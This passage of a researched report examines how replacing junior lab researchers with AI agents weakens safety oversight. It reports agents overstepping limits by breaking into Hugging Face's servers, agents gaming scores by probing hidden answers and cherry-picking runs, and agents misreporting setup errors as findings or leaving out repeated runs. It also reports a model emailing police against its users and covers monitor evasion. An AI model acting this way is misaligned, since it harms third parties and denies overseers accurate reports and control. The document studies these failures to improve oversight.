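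Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make colleagues less willing to object. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." If so, the firings could silence many people at once. The evidence comes from the three themselves, who have an interest in the claim, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who stayed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

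None of the three was junior. Korbak had a doctorate and had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the research organization Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. But Wang had first come to OpenAI as an intern in 2019 and co-authored a report on trustworthy AI development there. She later coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used. A lab without interns would have to find people like her elsewhere.

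Apart from those who signed mass letters, which were open to almost anyone, the people who objected publicly in these cases were mostly experienced. Juniors may be too afraid to object, or they may object privately to their managers. If they don't object in private either, a lab without juniors would lose few objections. These cases can't show which is true, because they include only disputes that reached the press.

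### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, gives whistleblower protections to some of the people who might report a danger. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Contracts can't forbid these reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, and must report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports on to directors.

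The law defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes most safety researchers. It probably leaves out a junior engineer who prepares training data and happens to find something alarming in it. It also leaves out contractors, who are not employees. Other staff can use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report something they believe to be illegal, and a dangerous experiment may be legal.

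The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher who thinks a lab is checking its models carelessly may be unable to connect the careless checks to an incident of this size.

This part of the law also does not protect reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not have been protected disclosures, even if he was dismissed for them.

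Replacing informed staff with agents also makes the anonymous channel less useful, because it leaves fewer people who could report a problem and makes each of them easier to identify. A manager who reads an anonymous report can hardly guess who wrote it if 500 people knew about the problem, but if only five knew, a random guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the manager will do better by remembering who complained in a meeting.

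### Whether agents could object

If agents take over junior researchers' work, perhaps they could also raise the objections. An agent has no salary or shares to lose, so it wouldn't have a junior's reasons to keep quiet. Some models have already reported apparent wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic described such tests in a document it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When the model found evidence of serious misconduct by its users, and had the right tools and instructions to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police.

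Forethought recommends that labs make their agents refuse to help anyone bypass security or give a model secret loyalties. Such refusals would restore part of the check that human employees provide, because a leader would again need the cooperation of a person or agent able to refuse.

But the leader may also control the agent's training. If a model refuses an order, the leader can have it retrained to refuse less, which a manager can't do to an engineer. Davidson and colleagues note that lab employees already have access to "helpful-only" models with few safety restrictions. An agent also can't resign, and its refusal hinders the lab only until another model takes over the task.

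Copies of a model are also poor substitutes for independent people because they tend to make the same mistakes. 500 copies may be little more likely than one to report a problem. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, so apparently none of the agents had told a person at the company. Agents with normal safeguards might have behaved differently, since these agents ran on experimental models and the complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards when it experiments with models.

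Agents could also report too much. Suppose a lab's agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which involve wrongdoing. If the agents report nine of those ten and wrongly report one in every thousand innocent tasks, investigators will receive about 1,009 reports, of which nine are justified, and may soon stop reading them carefully. An agent often sees only a small part of a project, so it can mistake a legitimate security test for an attack. A dishonest manager can exploit this by dividing a harmful project into tasks that look harmless.

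People who work on AI safety have a deeper objection. They want humans to be able to correct and stop AI systems, partly because a system's values may be subtly wrong. An agent that acts against its operators whenever it thinks they are doing wrong is much harder to control, and a mistaken report to the police could ruin an innocent researcher. Refusing a task is less dangerous than reporting people, because the worst result is usually that the work doesn't get done.

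A lab could limit agents' objections to refusing a short list of clearly harmful actions and sending a record of each refusal to someone outside the team. Even then, that person would need to understand the work, have the authority to stop it, and not be the one who gave the order.

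## Who notices safety problems

AI labs employ people to look for faults in their models, but people also find faults by accident while doing other detailed work. Junior researchers do much of that work. When a lab gives it to agents, fewer people are in a position to notice faults this way.

### A test question in the training data

Suppose a junior researcher is removing duplicate documents from a model's training data. While scrolling through a sample, she recognizes a question from the lab's test of whether its models refuse dangerous requests. A model that sees the test during training may learn the expected answers, and passing it would then mean very little. She asks the colleague who runs the test, and he finds 300 more of its questions in the data.

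Nobody had asked her to look for test questions. She found one because she was looking through raw documents as part of the chore and knew enough about another team's work to recognize it. Asking about it took five minutes. Labs don't budget for discoveries like this, so a lab could stop making them without anyone realizing it.

Other routine tasks also give people a chance to notice problems. Someone who repeats a colleague's experiment and gets a different number has found either a mistake or a result that depended on luck. Someone watching a training run may see the model improve suspiciously fast, which can mean that it has learned to score well without doing the task.

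After the junior's discovery, the lab would probably write a program to search all its data for test questions, and the program would do this far better than she could. But somebody had to notice the problem first. Automated checks look for faults that people have already thought of, and people sometimes think of new ones by accident.

### What takes the junior's place

If an agent does the same chore, it may correctly remove four million duplicates but leave the test questions in the data, because they aren't duplicates. An automated monitor, which is software that checks agents' logs for forbidden behavior, finds none. A second agent reviews the code and approves it. The senior researcher reads a summary that gives the number of documents removed. The lab then trains its model on its own safety test, even though every part of this process worked.

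The agent could have recognized the question too, and a lab could tell its agents to report anything odd, but it is doubtful how well current agents would do this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A person who opened a few of those runs would probably have suspected the limit, but GPT-6 Astra presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look harmless.

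A summary can also leave out something that is plain in the log. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to develop a new training technique. Neither got far, and both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty runs will typically score almost two points above the method's true average. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

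Anyone who read the transcripts would have caught this quickly, but a senior researcher who read only the write-ups would probably have missed it. Epoch AI's researchers ended up checking every result themselves, but they knew they were testing the agents. A busy research team that wants the result to be true may check less carefully.

### Two checkers who each miss a fifth

A lab can respond by adding more checkers, which is cheap when they are agents. This helps less if the checkers miss the same faults.

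Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will catch 80% of what the first missed, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their mistakes are related, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for checkers that always miss the same faults. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. Out of 1,000 faults, 120 get past both checkers instead of 40.

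Adding more copies helps even less. The copies' verdicts would have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, all copies gave the same verdict on half of the faults and judged the other half independently.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed, unrelated errors | Faults missed, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Under this assumption, adding more copies cannot bring the share of missed faults below 10%, because all the copies miss the same tenth. The correlation of 0.5 is only an example. It will be higher for copies of one model with the same instructions, and lower for models from different companies or checkers that look at different evidence.

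By the same arithmetic, a lab could replace the second copy, which misses 20% of the faults, with a junior researcher who misses up to 60%, and the pair would still do as well, provided the junior's mistakes are unrelated to the first copy's. At 60%, the pair would miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of the faults, the same share as the two copies together.

This works only if the junior judges independently. A junior who pastes a puzzling log into Claude and accepts the explanation has roughly the same blind spots as Claude. People in one lab also learn from the same seniors and share many assumptions, so assuming zero correlation between their judgments is also too generous.

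Some evidence suggests that copies of a model think alike. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes teams of agents that researchers at Anthropic ran on an open research problem. Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few kinds of idea, while agents that each started from a different direction explored more widely and got better results. The study measured the agents' ideas rather than the faults they missed, but it suggests that a lab has to deliberately create variety among its copies.

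### When a model judges its own work

When the same model writes and reviews code, it may also favor its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a lab asked such a model to choose between an agent's analysis of a failed safety test and a junior researcher's, the model could choose the agent's even if the junior researcher's was better.

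A strong model may favor its own answer because of bias or because that answer is the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) separated the two using problems with known answers in mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Stronger models favored their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. But models still tended to favor their own answers when those were wrong, and stronger models did so more. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues examined 20 models and likewise found that greater ability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

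Part of this may be unrelated to authorship. A question that a model got wrong is probably hard for it, and it might accept another model's wrong answer just as easily. Either way, the lab's reviewer approves a mistake. If the same questions are hard for another company's model, switching to that model would help less than a lab might hope.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found a more encouraging result: four models showed little or no reluctance to accept corrections to their own writing. Each model wrote a draft that broke one of its instructions, then had to accept or reject an edit that fixed the problem. A fixed program, rather than another model, had confirmed both the error and the fix.

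These results are compatible if models accept corrections that are easy to verify but make mistakes when they have to judge quality themselves. AI reviewers would then be safest where a lab has a definite test, such as whether a program runs or a document stays within a length limit. A lab has no definite test for whether something looks strange, which is the judgment the junior made when she stopped at a familiar document.

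### One agent or nine

Agents working in a team can also each leave a problem for the others to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In each team, all nine agents ran on the same Claude model, and the study tested five models in turn.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this exercise if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients,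 so at least half of those with sepsis would be sent home.

Single agents usually chose to spend more and save more patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which also kept many of Darley and Latané's students in their seats during the seizure. Each programmer worked on one module, and teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they saw its failures less often. When an agent on a team did see that the program was sending sick patients home, it was more likely than a lone agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

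The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the plain team, averaged across the models. The last column gives the improvement that remains after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, saw the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
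| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made this programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. The document was a statement of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The lead made the team test and repair more. The document hardly changed how much the team tested and repaired, and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious within its own module.

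Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, telling them all to pass concerns up to the manager, and having agents review each other's work. Review did not reliably help even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The group chat helped some models, but its average effect could be due to chance.

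In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference in this task. A lab therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from one agent's behavior or from the same team's behavior on another task.

The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, which may be starker than the choices in most research. A Claude model also read the transcripts and recorded who had tested or ignored what. It already knew how each run had turned out, which could have led it to find more neglect in the bad runs, though it had to support each judgement with a quotation. The study compared agents only with each other, so it doesn't show that eight human juniors would have done better. Human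 juniors with narrow assignments may ignore the project as a whole just as often.

### Who noticed first at OpenAI

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers is the best-documented case of a lab missing this kind of problem. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about a month before any monitor raised the alarm, an internal team had seen agents doing things they were not allowed to do. A cybersecurity monitoring tool sent an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

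Routine maintenance gave staff another chance to notice the problem. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that an internal service failed on 4 July because the agents had overloaded it. Staff repaired the service and closed the security hole. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, which Hugging Face had already done.

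A person, a monitor and a breakdown each drew attention to the problem, but OpenAI did not stop the agents in time. The company concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The missing step was connecting an odd observation in May with an alert in June and a failed service in July. A researcher who had followed all three might have seen the pattern, but so might an agent with access to all the records. No public information indicates whether the team that noticed first was junior or senior, so the case is poor evidence that juniors in particular notice more.

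How people interpret an alert also affects whether they notice a safety problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone who treats an alert as a security matter will ask whether an outsider has broken in, and may relax on finding that the activity comes from the company's own test, whereas a specialist in model behavior would start to worry at that point.

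Better monitoring might have been enough to catch the problem. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. But OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards for this internal evaluation to see what the models could do. The company now plans to monitor its research systems more closely and centralize its response to incidents.

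*The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned web page, states that METR examined data on about 1,200 of the agents involved and found no evidence that any tried to warn a person, although three had considered it. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of giving a warning, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Either the agents were much less likely than that to give a warning, or their decisions to stay silent were correlated.

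People decided to slow down after the harm had occurred. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response to the incident, but does not identify who in the company made that decision. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, whose release began in early September. Such a pause costs a company a great deal, and it is hard to imagine that staff on call at the end of June felt free to order one because of a single alert.

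### A safety problem for nine agents

Safety research also includes much junior work, and agents have begun to do it. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. This task stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

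The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. In the study, two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

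Each agent worked in its own closed environment, where it proposed ideas, trained small models and analyzed the results. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate scoring system, which held the correct answers. They got better results when they planned their own work than when they were given a fixed procedure.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they had far more working time than two people have in a week and could submit unlimited attempts. But the agents cost about $22 an hour, well below the cost of a junior researcher at a lab, and they succeeded with some approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

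The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. They picked out runs that had scored well by chance and built on them. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they repaired the scoring environment, the agents found others.

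People therefore still had to check whether a high score meant that a method worked. They tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. One worked on both mathematics and programming problems, and the other only on mathematics. When they tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who had read only the headline result might have thought the problem was close to solved.

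Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing solutions would have. They expect both to get harder, because agents that learn only to raise a score may eventually produce ideas that nobody can follow. For now, they argue, the bottleneck in this kind of research has moved from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't cheat.

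### Why safety could improve

The research that agents did for $18,000 might otherwise not have happened, because safety teams have more ideas than people to test them. Wen and colleagues point out that each hour a researcher spends on a well-defined problem is an hour not spent on vaguer questions that need human judgement more. If agents take the well-defined problems, the same staff can investigate more questions.

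Monitors can also read far more than people can. If people have time to read 2% of the agents' logs and spot 80% of the faults in that part, they will find 1.6% of all the faults. A monitor that reads every log and spots only half the faults will find about thirty times as many. A lab that relied on curious juniors to read the logs of thousands of agents would miss nearly all the faults.

Automated monitors avoid the problems that arise when researchers are tired, skim the last hundred pages before a deadline or worry about annoying a manager. They can also raise alerts when few people are working, as on Saturday 27 June, when OpenAI's alert came and many researchers were presumably at home. Accidental discoveries are unreliable. The junior in the example might have scrolled past the test question or assumed that somebody had put it there on purpose.

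These advantages are largest for faults that a monitor can recognize. If it misses a whole category, reading every log won't help, and the number of alerts won't show what is missing. People who read even 2% of the logs can help reveal the gap. Out of 1,000 faults, they would come across about 20 and spot 16. If the monitor had missed 8 of those 16, the lab would know that the monitor was probably missing about half of all faults.

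Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. Pachocki has doubts about relying on models' written reasoning because advanced models can manipulate this text and can now complete some complex tasks without writing any. Kahn quotes him as expecting that AI progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring." This prediction deserves some weight because Pachocki's company would benefit from good monitors and has good reason to call them adequate.

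### The safety staff who remain

A safety team's junior work includes running standard tests, labeling examples of bad behavior and reading long transcripts to see what a model did. Agents can already do much of this. *Aligning AI Teams*, for example, used a Claude model to read transcripts, a task that a research team might once have given to assistants. Epoch AI graded its models' work by hand, which is slower, but people comparing an experiment with its write-up recognized that a 22% rate of missing answers came from a mistake in the setup. A grader prone to the same error as the agent might have accepted it as a finding.

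If labs automate junior research work, the people left on safety teams will mostly be senior staff who design evaluations, investigate what the monitors flag and decide whether a result is reliable enough to use. Until now, people have prepared for these jobs partly by reading transcripts until they could recognize a misbehaving model, so a safety team that stops reading them faces the same loss of supervisory skill as any other team that automates its junior work.

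Safety teams are also small, and automation could make each departure more damaging. In a team of four seniors and eight juniors, three dismissals like those at OpenAI would remove a quarter of the staff. If agents had replaced the eight juniors, the same dismissals would leave one person.

Somebody also has to be on call. In June 2026, the staff on call had to judge whether an evaluation should continue, and they needed to understand both security and model behavior to judge this well. The work looks junior and is an obvious candidate for automation because most alerts turn out to be harmless and following them up is dull. A lab might reasonably let agents sort the alerts, but it would still need a person on call who could recognize the rare serious one and had the authority to stop the run.

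## Ways a lab could keep its people trained and its work checked

People who can recognize a rare serious alert have usually seen many harmless ones. A lab whose agents do the routine work has to arrange that practice deliberately and check whether its staff still understand what the agents build. Proposals exist for both, but hardly any have been tried in a lab, so most of the evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and hospitals.

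### An oral examination for research teams

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test understanding directly. Independent auditors choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changes a lab's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or a finished experiment. Whoever directed the agent runs behind it and accepted the results has to answer for the whole contribution, even if it consists of hundreds of runs.

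The auditors first learn the lab's systems, as a new engineer would. They then study the contribution's code, design and records without telling the team. If they decide to go ahead, they call a meeting at too short notice for the team to learn what it should already know. The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defense. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails, and they follow up to expose rehearsed answers. Contributors may use AI to find and display a file, but they have to answer the questions themselves. The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, so contributors have to disclose anything they learned later.

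| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, root causes of its behavior |

The last row keeps the standard achievable, since nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do. A team that built a data filter would have to explain in depth how the filter recognizes duplicates and why it once deleted poetry. The team would also have to show that it had looked carefully at the test results, but it would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does.

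A team passes if at least one member can answer each important question. A team with gaps only in less critical areas passes conditionally and gets a deadline for filling them. A team with even one critical gap fails, and the lab must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. If a team never finds time for the meeting, the lab puts that team's work on hold too. Failures must not affect anyone's performance review.

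The audit needs only one person who can answer each question, so a senior who built a system with six agents could pass it alone. It would catch work that nobody understands but miss work that only one person understands. A lab could fix this by requiring two people who can answer each question, which would also give the senior a reason to involve a junior.

### What seventeen audits can show

If a share f of contributions would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, the same arithmetic as for the chance that somebody speaks up. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits a lab would need:

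| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of a lab's work is flawed, auditors who check 17 pieces every three months have a 99% chance of finding at least one flawed piece, assuming they recognize every one they examine. If they recognize only half, the chance drops to 90%.

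Finding no failures is less informative. If 5% of contributions would fail, there is still a 42% chance that all seventeen audits find nothing. In a lab with 2,000 contributions a quarter, that 5% would be 100 contributions that their own teams can't adequately explain. Auditors would therefore also look for warning signs, such as very large changes that nobody commented on.

No lab has piloted these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of real-world experience is a serious limitation and that their grading criteria are immature. They suggest a pilot in which two auditors, working full-time for about three months, carry out at least 22 audits, and failures don't stop any releases. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's. At an invented rate of $300 an hour, the auditors would cost $300,000, half the yearly cost of the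 median OpenAI researcher's AI use at list prices.

The pilot could show whether auditors agree with each other and whether they can prepare in the time allowed. If the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. A 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that audits would help. In it, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve understanding even in teams that are never audited.

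Finding auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than money. They need to know as much as the lab's own experts, and few people with that knowledge work elsewhere. Those who do may depend on the lab for income or access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The standard would also conflict with how some labs want to work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, wrote in July 2026 that the company was moving towards a stage where hundreds or thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception," but people who look only at exceptions would struggle to explain the rest of the work.

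### Figures that could give an early warning

Audits examine a few pieces of work closely. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that cover a whole lab. Four of them relate directly to staffing and oversight.

| Measure | What it could show | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount by team and seniority | Whether the junior layer is shrinking | Labs, from personnel records; outsiders, roughly, from LinkedIn | Funding and strategy also change headcount |
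| How researchers spend their time | How many hours go into checking agents' work | Labs, using software that outside groups could build | Intrusive, and misses how hard people are thinking |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on AI when, for example, they start a large training run | Labs, by surveying staff at each sign-off; governments, through confidential reports | Staff may understate AI's role |
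| Reviews of how well oversight caught defects | How many faults get past each kind of check | Labs, by tracking a random sample of agents' output | People disagree about what counts as a defect |

Headcount is the easiest measure to start with, because labs already have the records. A yearly count by seniority would show whether Anthropic ever had many junior engineers, which the LinkedIn profiles could not show. The total alone could mislead. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so a lab might hire more people while employing fewer juniors.

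The survey on decisions would cover, for example, whether an AI proposed the options, whether staff adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and whether the AI pointed out a risk that changed the outcome. Because the answers could reveal a lab's strategy to rivals, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

Defect reviews take the most effort and are easy to misread. If a lab finds serious defects in 3% of the changes that people reviewed and in 1% of those they did not, the difference is probably because teams sent their riskiest changes to human reviewers, not because review caused defects. To learn what review achieves, the lab would have to choose some changes for review at random.

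None of these figures shows whether juniors are learning, and Bodkin and colleagues object that none comes with a limit at which a lab must act. The figures would be more useful for deciding where to audit. A team that spends less time on checking while its defects increase is an obvious candidate.

### Practice in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014), a NASA-led study, found that pilots who used automation still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. How well pilots kept these mental skills seemed to depend on how actively they supervised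 the automation.

If researchers are like pilots in this respect, requiring seniors to write some code by hand every month might preserve a skill they would have kept anyway. The equivalent of knowing where the aircraft is would be knowing what a project has tried and which of its results to trust. Researchers would lose that knowledge if they read only summaries of the agents' work instead of following it closely.

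*Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends training and operating practices to airlines, including for manual flying. One of the FAA's advisory committees, ACT ARC, proposed that airlines adopt policies to maintain manual skills and formally assess the risks of practicing on ordinary flights. Both are recommendations, so an airline can do less. Casner's results support practicing, but they don't show that the guidance has made flying safer, which would be hard to demonstrate because serious accidents are so rare.

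In the United States, a person who runs a nuclear reactor's controls must hold a federal license, which requires a written examination and an operating test. The license lasts six years, with regular retesting. Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before they return to the controls. A lab could copy this practice requirement by limiting on-call duty to people who have recently investigated real alerts.

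These rules keep operators in practice, but licensed operators can still make serious mistakes. Those on duty at Three Mile Island in 1979 misread the accident and shut off cooling water that the reactor needed. The industry then improved its simulators, training, control rooms and inspections together, so nobody can say how much of the later safety record is due to licensing. Bodkin and colleagues add that reactors, unlike AI systems, follow well-understood principles. An examiner can therefore list the reactor faults that every operator must recognize, but no equally reliable list exists for AI research.

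Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, helps maintain the supply of doctors by paying hospitals towards the cost of training residents. A hospital then loses less when a newly trained surgeon leaves for a competitor. In 1997 Congress capped the number of posts that Medicare supports at most hospitals, yet the number of residents kept growing, partly because hospitals paid for extra posts themselves. This suggests that many residents were worth employing for their labor. Labs have less of that reason to employ juniors when agents can do the work, so public money may matter more for AI research than it did for medicine. But funding a post doesn't guarantee that the trainee gets enough practice, as Beane's surgical residents found.

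### Reserved posts, rotation and credit

A lab could set aside a fixed number of junior posts each year, whatever its agents can do. If the firm in Friebel and colleagues' simulation had kept twenty juniors in the first period instead of one, it would have had about eight new seniors in the second. If training a graduate costs $500,000, as in the earlier example, fifty reserved posts would cost $25 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

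Senior researchers' time for training juniors is hard to find. If each junior needs four hours of a senior's time a week, fifty juniors take up the equivalent of five full-time seniors. The lab would also have to reserve work for the juniors, or they would spend their days passing requests to agents. They could, for example, diagnose some failed runs by hand before seeing the agent's explanation, then work out the reasons for any differences. This would delay a few experiments by a day or so. Fellowships offer similar practice, but usually only for a few months.

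Juniors could also spend three months in safety review, where they would read agents' transcripts, follow up alerts with the person on call and sit in on audits of other teams. They would see how several systems fail and know whom to tell if they later noticed something odd. Bodkin and colleagues mention rotation as a way to bring technical knowledge into internal auditing, and they bar auditors from judging work they helped to produce or supervise. That rule should also keep juniors from auditing teams they hope to join, because few people will fail the work of someone they want as a boss.

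Rotation would bring new perspectives to the review team, but some of its members would always be beginners. They would need a senior reviewer who could act on a junior's suspicion by stopping a run. Naming a safety lead helped some teams of agents, but those leads had permission to change any file. A junior with the same title and no power to change anything would probably achieve much less.

Promotion rules could encourage mentoring. A researcher who spends an afternoon a week teaching has less finished work to show at the end of the year, so a lab that rewards only finished work discourages mentoring. The lab could instead ask juniors' later managers what those juniors can do without help, and credit whoever taught them. Since shares matter more than titles at the labs, the credit would have to affect share grants to have much influence.

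Credit for reporting faults needs more care. Paying for each report would encourage many trivial ones, and rewarding only confirmed faults would discourage people with incomplete evidence, which is what the engineers had before the *Challenger* launch. A sensible rule would credit any well-reasoned report, even if it turned out to be wrong. US aviation encourages reporting mainly by removing penalties. NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The system has collected a very large number of reports since 1976, though it is hard to know how many accidents they prevented.

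Using audit grades to decide promotions would undermine the audits. If passing earned credit, failing would count against people by comparison, and teams would have more reason to rehearse their answers.

### What six companies promised in December

The most concrete commitments so far are in a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

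The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

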